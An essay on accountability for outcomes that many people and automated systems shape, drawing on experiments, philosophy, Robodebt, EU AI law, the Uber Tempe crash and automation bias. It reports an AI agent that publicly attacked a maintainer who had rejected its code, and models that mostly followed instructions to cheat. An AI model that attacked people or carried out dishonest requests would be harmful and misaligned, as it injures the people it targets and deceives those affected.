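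Having someone else announce an unfair decision may not protect the decision maker from blame. In an experiment reported in *Shifting blame?*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson told recipients how much money they would get. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced the unfair news. Garofalo and Rott, who ran the experiment, attribute this to how the spokespeople delivered it.

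In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people who delegate to machines. In their first experiment, 597 people in the United States saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could gain by lying. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. The others had to instruct a simple program. When they specified what it should report for each number, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they picked a set of training examples, about half chose the honest set. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. In a second experiment, people who had chosen to use the program gave very similar instructions.

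Nobody else had a say in these reports, so each participant's choice was decisive. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without asking for one. That can't explain why honesty also fell among people who wrote exact rules, which the researchers hadn't expected. The 15% figure is partly due to the scoring, which counted only one of the dial's seven settings as honest, but the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

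In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human agents and AI models. They asked for about as much cheating from each in the die task. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, they asked for slightly more cheating from the models, wanting them to declare 82.9% of the income, compared with 85.0% for human agents. The agents differed much more in how often they followed instructions to cheat as much as possible. Human agents followed only about 25 to 40% of them, even though refusing cost them money, while the models followed about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

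The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which have all since been superseded, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models would respond. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions reduced cheating the most. The human agents' behaviour is less likely to go out of date. It matters for anyone replacing staff with software, because subordinates can refuse to carry out a decision, and most of these people refused at least some of what they were asked to do.

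### Colleagues who talk and are watched

The experiment in Bonn differed from decisions in organisations, where people know one another, discuss their choices and will meet again. The students chose once, in silence, and collected their pay in sealed envelopes so that even the experimenters handing them over didn't know what they had earned. Falk's sequential game is closer to a meeting because each person knows what the earlier ones did, but participants still couldn't argue with the first person to take the money.

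Talking can make people behave better or worse. Feess and colleagues cite a study by Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig in which groups lied more than individuals, even when each person's pay depended only on their own report, and attribute this to communication. Behnk and colleagues list other studies in which groups deceived people less than individuals did, at least under some conditions. People in a group can share arguments for honesty as easily as excuses for lying, and the experiments don't yet allow a confident prediction about which will have more influence.

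Strong social norms may also limit the effect. Campos-Mercade reports that Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tried a similar experiment with donations for leprosy surgery in India, and did not find that people in groups gave less often. They suggest that the excuse "someone else will do it anyway" loses its force when most people strongly disapprove of the act. Outside the laboratory, Richard Philpot and colleagues studied surveillance footage of public conflicts in several countries and found that victims were more likely to get help when more people were present.

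Being watched might also restrain people, and psychologists have tested this by making them justify their judgements. Observers seem to notice whose vote was decisive. Feess and colleagues cite an experiment on sequential voting by Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, in which people punished the voter whose choice settled an unfair outcome more severely than they punished the others. A committee member who expects this has a reason to avoid casting the deciding vote, but not necessarily a reason to prevent the harm.

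Refusing can cost far more in an organisation than 10 euros, but it can also achieve more. Nobody in the mouse experiment could see a refusal in time to copy it, whereas an accountant who won't sign the books may alert colleagues, auditors or the police. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to hide Enron's losses before it went bankrupt in 2001, later said that the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that this did not excuse what he did.

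## Can anyone be held responsible when many people contributed?

Andrew Fastow's part in Enron's fraud was easy to identify because he had helped to design it. Most people who contribute to an organisation's failures do less and know less than he did, which makes it harder to blame any of them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) was the first to analyse this as the problem of many hands, in an article about government officials.

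Thompson proposed judging each official separately, and rejected the two usual solutions of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming everyone together. To be responsible, an official must have helped to cause the outcome and acted without compulsion or excusable ignorance. Officials usually excuse themselves by denying that they met one of these criteria. Those who say "they would have found someone else" are denying that they made a difference, and those who say "nobody told me" are pleading ignorance.

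*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) argues that the criteria for holding individuals responsible cover more people than they seem to. Perhaps no individual caused all the damage from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, but investigators can still find out who ignored warnings about faulty equipment. An executive also can't plead ignorance just because he didn't foresee which crew would skip which procedure, since crews under pressure skip procedures often enough that a competent executive should expect it.

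Thompson thinks investigators often stop looking for the individuals responsible too early. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and one of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have split the commission. The commission instead blamed a "failure of imagination", and reported that information "was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it. Thompson objects that nobody could tell from these findings which jobs needed redesigning. Investigators need to know who did what even if they don't intend to punish anyone.

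He accepts that individual responsibility has limits. After investigators have blamed everyone for their own mistakes, the harm may still be much greater than those mistakes seem to account for. He proposes making particular people responsible for monitoring and repairing the organisation's structure. Someone would then have to answer for the next failure, although no one would be held responsible for the rest of the past harm.

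### Four ways to assign responsibility

Bovens (2005), in *Public Accountability*, lists four strategies for a court, parliament or other forum that faces many hands.

Under the corporate strategy, the forum holds the organisation itself to account, so it doesn't have to work out who did what. But a penalty may come too late or hurt innocent members along with guilty ones, and if the organisation is a public body, taxpayers pay. The strategy also assumes that organisations learn from penalties. Bovens doubts that they always do, because they tend to put their other objectives ahead of outside norms.

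Under the hierarchical strategy, the person at the top answers to the outside world for everything and questions subordinates internally. This is quick and clear, but the person at the top may not have known about the problem, as Jesse Moore did not know of the objections to launching Challenger. The strategy can also be too easy on leaders. Thompson observes that a politician who publicly takes full responsibility usually suffers few consequences, and that the announcement often ends the search for anyone else responsible.

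The collective strategy lets the forum hold any member to account for what the whole organisation did. That may be fair for a small board whose members decide everything together. But in a large department, it treats the person who designed an unlawful policy the same as the person who objected to it.

The individual strategy judges each person by their own contribution. It is the fairest of the four and the closest to Thompson's view, but it is slow and expensive. An investigator has to reconstruct who knew what and when, often from the accounts of people who have good reason to say they have forgotten. The investigation may also find many small faults, none serious enough to justify a punishment that seems to match the harm.

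### Robodebt

Australia has used several of these strategies in response to one failure. From 2015 to 2019 its government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. The scheme compared the income people had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office, and often assumed they had earned the annual amount evenly over the year.

Suppose a student earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging turned this into 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden income while on benefits. She then had to prove that she hadn't. By law, her benefits depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight. The government claimed at least 1.7 billion dollars in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people.

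The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 said no new law was needed.

The corporate strategy led to compensation. The government agreed in 2020 to settle a class action by paying 112 million dollars, on top of refunding and cancelling debts. In 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million. Taxpayers paid for this, including the people who had received the false debts.

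The hierarchical strategy achieved little. Scott Morrison took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and was prime minister when the scheme collapsed. In June 2020 he apologised for any hurt or harm it had caused, but stayed in office. The Royal Commission later found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. His department had told him that the law would have to change, and he did not ask why the final proposal said otherwise. The Commission was therefore blaming him for his own conduct and not simply for being the minister. Morrison rejected the finding.

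Nobody seriously proposed the collective strategy. It would have been unjust because it would have held Colleen Taylor responsible, a compliance officer who had warned the head of the department that ran the scheme about the false debts.

The individual strategy took longest. The Royal Commission put its recommendations for action against individuals in a sealed chapter and referred them to other bodies. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times between them. It named two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, but could not penalise either because both had left. Leon replied that she had stopped the scheme as soon as she received definitive legal advice. The national anti-corruption body decided in June 2024 not to investigate the six people referred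 to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

Robodebt supports Thompson's advice to describe failures narrowly. No single person carried out all of Robodebt, but identifiable people left the legal advice out of the proposal, and others failed to act on warnings. Finding them took nine years from the Cabinet decision, and that delay is a strong practical objection to relying on the individual strategy alone.

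### When a group decides what its members reject

A court can order a government to pay without deciding whether the government itself deserves blame. Some philosophers believe groups can deserve blame, and one of their main arguments comes from a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma.

Suppose a hospital's rules require it to suspend a surgeon if she broke a safety rule and the breach harmed a patient. Three panel members consider her case.

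| | Did she break a rule? | Did the breach harm the patient? | Should the hospital suspend her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent. If the panel votes on the suspension directly, it will let the surgeon keep working even though it has found that she meets both conditions for suspension. If it votes on the two conditions and applies the rule, it will suspend her even though most members think it shouldn't.

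There could also be a third condition, that she had no good excuse. If Baker and Costa think she had none, while Ahmed thinks she had one, each condition passes by two votes to one. The hospital then suspends her, even though all three members now believe that it shouldn't. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that none of the members can be held responsible for a result like this.

Pettit and Christian List proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent results for every combination of views if it treats members equally and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. A group that wants to be consistent must therefore sometimes take a position that most or all of its members reject.

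In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit infer from this that a well-organised group has judgements of its own, which aren't just a summary of its members'. They think such a group can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the options and can control which one it takes. They also worry that if nobody could blame a company, people could escape blame by setting one up and acting through it. Their argument covers only groups that reason together. If the members of a parliament all vote for a bill for different reasons, it is less clear that the parliament has any reason of its own.

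Individualists reply that the members had more control than the puzzle suggests. Braham and van Hees point out in *Voids or Fragmentation* that the members could have voted strategically. If Baker had voted that the surgeon broke no rule, that condition would have failed and the surgeon would have kept her job. Baker is responsible for the suspension because she could have tried to prevent it.

The reply works well for a committee choosing a policy, where members often consider the result when they vote, but it is much less convincing for the hospital panel. Baker believes the surgeon broke the rule, and she has a duty to say so. Braham and van Hees call this a normative void, meaning that nobody is responsible, and the only reason is that a moral rule forbids the vote that would have prevented the outcome. Whoever wrote the panel's procedure, though, could have let members reconsider a result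 that nobody wanted.

### When nobody meets the conditions

Braham and van Hees use three conditions for holding someone responsible for an outcome:

1. Agency. The person can act intentionally, make plans and tell right from wrong.
2. Causal contribution. The person's action was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome.
3. Avoidance. The person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

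A person can meet the second condition without being pivotal. If three directors all vote for an illegal payment that needs only two votes, none of them could have stopped it alone. But each vote was a necessary part of a pair that was enough to pass it, so every director contributed. The same reasoning applies to the students in Bonn who chose to have mice killed. Each was a cause, and each could have refused, even if someone else in the group was almost certain to kill.

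A group can still produce an outcome for which nobody is responsible, which Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void. In their example, two friends forget to agree on a meeting place, and one goes to a railway station while the other goes to a café. Neither could have made missing each other less likely by choosing differently. A voting procedure can also create a responsibility void. Suppose two officials in separate buildings must each choose one of two evacuation routes, and the evacuation can begin only if they choose the same one. If neither can tell what the other will do, either choice has a 50% chance of causing a delay, so neither official meets the avoidance condition.

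Voids can also come from reasonable mistakes. Three committee members might each have good evidence that the other two will oppose a harmful plan. If each votes for it as a protest, sure that it will fail, it passes unanimously. Each reasonably believes that a yes vote cannot affect the outcome, so voting no seems no safer. Braham and van Hees consider such voids rare in committees but are less confident about other settings.

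They also prove that a procedure with at least three possible outcomes can avoid both voids and fragmented responsibility only if it gives one person the power to force any outcome. Responsibility is fragmented when people answer for different features of the same result. Suppose a hiring committee has a three-way tie between Ben and Alice, who both study voting theory, and Charlie, who studies statistics, and the chair picks Ben. The member who voted for Alice helped to bring about the hiring of a voting theorist but did her best to avoid hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie helped to bring about the hiring of a man but did their best to avoid hiring a voting theorist.

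Braham and van Hees do not treat this as an argument for a single decision maker. They would rather accept fragmented responsibility than a dictator or a void. The theorem covers every feature of an outcome, including trivial ones such as whether the new colleague wears glasses. It shows only that a void or fragmentation is possible under a procedure, not that either is common.

### How computers spread the blame

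In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing. The first was the problem of many hands. The second was bugs, since developers could treat errors as an unavoidable part of software for which nobody was to blame. The third was the use of the computer as a scapegoat, as when a clerk says the system made the mistake. The fourth was ownership without liability, where companies claimed the rights to their programs but used licences to deny responsibility for any damage.

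All four could affect the florist whose bank refused her a loan. Many people shaped her score, and the supplier might blame a bug if the score was wrong. The loan officer can say that the computer turned her down, and the supplier's contract may exclude any claim against it. Each explanation could be partly true, which makes it hard for her to know where to complain.

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies calls an arrangement like this an accountability sink. Nguyen and colleagues describe such a sink as a structure that absorbs blame so that nobody can be identified as answerable. Their examples are dense bureaucracies and opaque algorithms. The loan officer is part of such a sink if he can't change the bank's cut-off or pass the florist's complaint to someone who can.

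AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, involve even more contributors. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine how the EU's AI Act divides duties between the companies that make models, build systems from them and use those systems. The Act depends on each company being able to manage its risks using what its suppliers disclose. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that users will get enough detail in time, or the technical means to monitor and override an agent. Many of the tools that agents rely on also come from firms outside the Act's main categories, so contracts have to cover what the Act does not. They suggest that the EU's AI Office could start by pooling information that no single company has.

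### Do responsibility gaps exist?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would create a responsibility gap, because their makers and users can't predict what the machines will do, and people aren't responsible for what they couldn't foresee. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later distinguished four gaps: nobody may deserve blame, nobody may be able to explain what happened, officials may be unable to answer to the public, and people may not recognise their duty to prevent harm.

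*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) calls those who think the gap cannot be closed fatalists, and contrasts them with deflationists. One argument that there is no gap is that a person can be responsible without having foreseen the particular harm. Nobody who worked on Robodebt could have predicted that it would bill a particular student, but they only needed to know that averaging would produce false debts for people with uneven incomes. Similarly, someone who releases an unpredictable machine among the public may be responsible for taking that risk, whatever the machine does.

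Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He thinks people hold one another responsible in several ways, some of which concern future conduct. A hospital can require a company to explain and correct a faulty program even if nobody at the company deserves to be punished. Peter Königs (2022) supposes that gaps exist but questions why they would be a serious problem. People already live with accidents that are nobody's fault, and victims can receive compensation even when nobody is to blame.

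The best answer to Königs is John Danaher's 2016 argument that when a robot causes serious harm, people will want to punish someone even though nobody is a suitable target. They may then choose a convenient target, such as an operator who becomes a moral crumple zone. If so, the gap matters mainly because an innocent person may be punished, and less because a guilty one escapes. However, this is a prediction about behaviour, and a legal system that compensates victims promptly might weaken the demand for a culprit.

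### Twenty conditions and one AI agent

Nguyen and colleagues go further than the philosophers who worry about gaps in responsibility. They argue that under some arrangements nobody can be held accountable for an AI system, however hard people try. They derived 20 conditions that undermine accountability, first from 15 research papers and then from 27 interviews with technical, legal and social specialists, originally conducted for a broader project. These conditions include unclear laws, systems too fast for people to supervise, and managers without the authority to intervene.

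They then applied the list to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-sounding identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

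The researchers used three public sources and found 17 of the 20 conditions in the OpenClaw case. That count makes the lack of accountability look worse than it is, because some of the conditions are equally true of a car: the agent isn't a legal person, isn't a natural person and can't learn from punishment. A computer scientist they interviewed gave the example of a dog bite, where the victim sues the owner. The researchers also acknowledge that OpenClaw was an extreme case, so the result is weak evidence about AI systems in general.

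When Nguyen and colleagues say that effort can't help, they mean effort within an existing arrangement. They accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible, and such changes could remove many of the conditions found in OpenClaw. If operators had to register their agents, Shambaugh would have known whom to complain to, and if the law overrode the software licence, he might have had someone to sue. A company whose staff spread responsibility too thinly can appoint someone to answer for the system.

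The researchers place the conditions on a scale of how hard they are to remove. Existing measures can address some, many require new rules or incentives that powerful companies may resist, and a few are impossible to remove because AI systems lack the capacities that accountability requires. Even for those few, the researchers suggest making people liable regardless of fault or restricting the system's use. Their evidence supports the claim that an AI system cannot itself answer for harm, but not that nobody can, so the list is more useful for identifying what needs to change.

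### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to prove mathematically that accountability becomes impossible once AI systems are independent enough. They imagine people and AI systems dividing up responsibility for an outcome, and impose four requirements:

1. Only those who helped to cause the outcome get a share.
2. No one's share exceeds the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome, given their own action and what they knew.
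3. At least one share is large enough to matter.
4. The shares add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

The theorem concerns feedback loops, in which people and AI systems keep responding to one another. A loop might contain a diagnostic program, a program that recommends treatment and a doctor whose reactions feed back into the diagnosis. For each AI system, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts outside what a human would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Let a be the smallest product in the loop. They argue that nobody in the loop can predict certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − a. With n members, the shares can then add up to no more than

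n × (1 − a)

This total is less than 1 whenever a is greater than 1 − 1/n, a threshold called the Accountability Horizon. For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. In the medical example, a is only 0.175, and the shares could add up to as much as 2.475. In a hypothetical trading firm, a is 0.621, which leaves a maximum of 1.137. If the trading programs became more independent and a rose to 0.7, the maximum would fall to 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility would belong to nobody.

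The argument depends mostly on the second requirement, which is hard to accept. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him. The man could predict only a one-in-six chance of death, so under this requirement he would get at most a sixth of the responsibility. The other five sixths would go unassigned because nobody else caused the death, even though no AI or feedback loop was involved. Most people would say that the man is fully responsible because he knew the risk he was taking. The tracing condition for military systems similarly requires that someone could understand what a system may do, not that they could predict each result.

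The revolver example also undermines the claim that a satisfactory division always exists below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof assumes that the members' chances of predicting the outcome add up to at least 1, and here they don't. Their simulations of 3,000 invented groups can't show whether the claim is true because, as they acknowledge, the simulations check only that the model behaves as the formulas predict.

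Independence also doesn't always make an outcome hard to predict. A hospital may not know what its software will recommend tomorrow but still know from experience that the software will harm somebody most months.

Under the fourth requirement, responsibility is a fixed total, so each person's share leaves less for the others. Courts don't always divide it that way. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of several people who caused it together. The requirement also has the strange result that adding a person can appear to solve the problem of many hands. If the trading firm's smallest loop had four members instead of three, the shares could add up to 1.2 even with *a* at 0.7, and the theorem would no longer rule out a full division.

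Someone who accepts all four requirements can still avoid the theorem by changing the arrangement. It doesn't apply if people review the AI systems' output and nothing feeds back within the same round of decisions. The firm could also make its programs less independent. Tibebu and Shemtaga also suggest holding groups of members responsible together instead of giving each member a separate share. They add that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

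## What can the person in the loop control?

One way to escape Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem is to have people review an AI system's output before it takes effect. Lawmakers also favour this safeguard, and the loan officer who signed the florist's refusal is supposed to provide it. How much he can do depends on what he can find out and change once her score reaches him.

### What the AI Act requires

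Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this work must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
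2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override its output;
5. interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

The article doesn't require anyone to approve each output, so a bank might comply by having its officer supervise the system ("on the loop") rather than approve each decision ("in the loop"). The provision on automation bias is also modest, since making people aware of the bias is much easier than freeing them from it.

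Article 14 mainly concerns the companies that make the systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of organisations that use them. These organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how long a review should take, so a bank that expects its officer to clear thirty files a day would have to judge for itself whether that is too many.

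The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A recital to the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the two may work for different organisations and that one may be the system's operator. If lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, areas where a false match could deprive someone of their freedom.

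As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law in July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include those used for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

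Systems already in use before December 2027 come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that installs its scoring model before December 2027 and never changes its design significantly may therefore never have to meet Article 14 for that model. The 2026 regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it weakened the related duty to ensure that staff understand AI well enough. Organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

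Regulators will also have to decide how to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that the loan officer has attended a course and has a button for overriding the score. Even if he meets both requirements, he might fail an experiment that puts wrong scores into his files and counts how many he notices.

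### When the score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the florist's loan. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

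The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid the rule by having an employee sign the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

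The court held that calculating the score could itself be the decision. It read "decision" broadly, to include any act that significantly affects someone, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the agency that produces it has made an automated decision, which is unlawful unless an exception applies.

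The judges worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone counted as the decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. The judgment therefore puts the duty to explain on the organisation that has the information. If an outside agency calculated the florist's score and her bank almost always followed it, the agency would have made a decision about her before the officer opened the file.

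The court did not say how closely a lender has to follow a score before the rule applies. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it added to what people can demand. The case was about a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract costing about 10 euros a month. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Both judgments help the applicant more than the reviewer, since neither requires anyone to tell the loan officer how the score works.

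In its 2025 package, the Commission also proposed loosening Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that an early draft by the member states had dropped the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on the data protection changes, which the European Parliament must also accept.

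The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of the rule. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's reliability. An officer who simply follows the score would probably not count as meaningfully involved. This matters less than it would in the EU, because the Act allows most automated decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them respond, contest the decision and ask for human intervention. Tighter restrictions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

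### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

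| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.2 | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each change made the software discard her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. |
| 1.2 | The software calculated that a collision was imminent, and a programmed one-second delay began. |
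| 0.2 | The delay ended. The car sounded an alert and started to slow down gently. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel, which switched the system off. |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h), and Vasquez braked just afterwards. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to delay braking because they feared that false alarms would make it brake violently. They had also programmed it not to brake at full force if that could no longer prevent a collision. The software did not account for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

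The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled this whenever its own system was driving, so that the two would not interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter and found that its braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record how the system performed. It then removed the second person, who might have noticed a colleague looking away. A camera filmed the operators, but their supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager or formal safety plan.

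The NTSB found that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television programme and that she had looked down repeatedly during the trip. She looked up about a second before impact. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the programme and had been reading work messages on another device. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing of the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

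In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The next year a grand jury charged Vasquez, the only person prosecuted, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the system and the company behind it. The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the person protects the machine. The operator can end up with the blame without anyone intending it, because the operator is usually the last person to have acted and the easiest to see.

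Elish developed the idea from two earlier accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators thought it was shut while it was letting out cooling water. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. The plane crashed, killing all 228 people on board. The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the panel and decided how much practice pilots should get.

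Vasquez's case resembles these in many ways. She did not choose the one-second delay, disable the Volvo's brakes or remove her colleague. Uber had also asked her to watch for hours for something that almost never happens, a task that people do badly.

There is still a good case for blaming Vasquez. She was paid to watch the road, Uber's rules banned operators from using their phones, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. She therefore meets Braham and van Hees's avoidance condition. If courts excused every operator whose employer was careless, operators would also have less reason to pay attention.

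Vasquez and the people who designed her job can both be blamed, so Elish's idea is more convincing as a criticism of blaming only the operator than as a defence of her. Punishing Vasquez could make other operators more careful, but it couldn't put a second operator back in the car. Uber did that when it resumed testing in December 2018, long before anyone charged her, and it also kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

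### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

Most reviewers have an easier task than Vasquez had, because the system shows them each output and waits for their decision, but they still miss many errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 46%.

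Reviewers can also fail to correct a system's bias. In an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair.

A reviewer who often disagrees with the system may do no better than the system alone. Suppose a system gets 95 of 100 files right. A reviewer who corrects two of its five mistakes but wrongly overrides three correct outputs leaves six mistakes, one more than before. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that when American bail judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

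Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This suggests a reviewer is most useful when they have knowledge the system lacks.

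Staff on a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a program that scores each child's risk. For a time, a technical fault made the program show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding one required a supervisor's approval. The staff had spoken to the callers and could look up families' records, so they had other grounds for doubting a score.

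A later study of the same hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, 2022), compared the staff's decisions with those the program would have made alone. The program would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. The staff reduced it to 9. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions were more accurate, and the study's findings on accuracy were mixed.

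Reviewers also need time and an idea of where to look. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they focused, for example, on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. Reviewers have to learn what those weaknesses are first, which they are unlikely to do with 15 seconds per answer.

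### Justifying the system first

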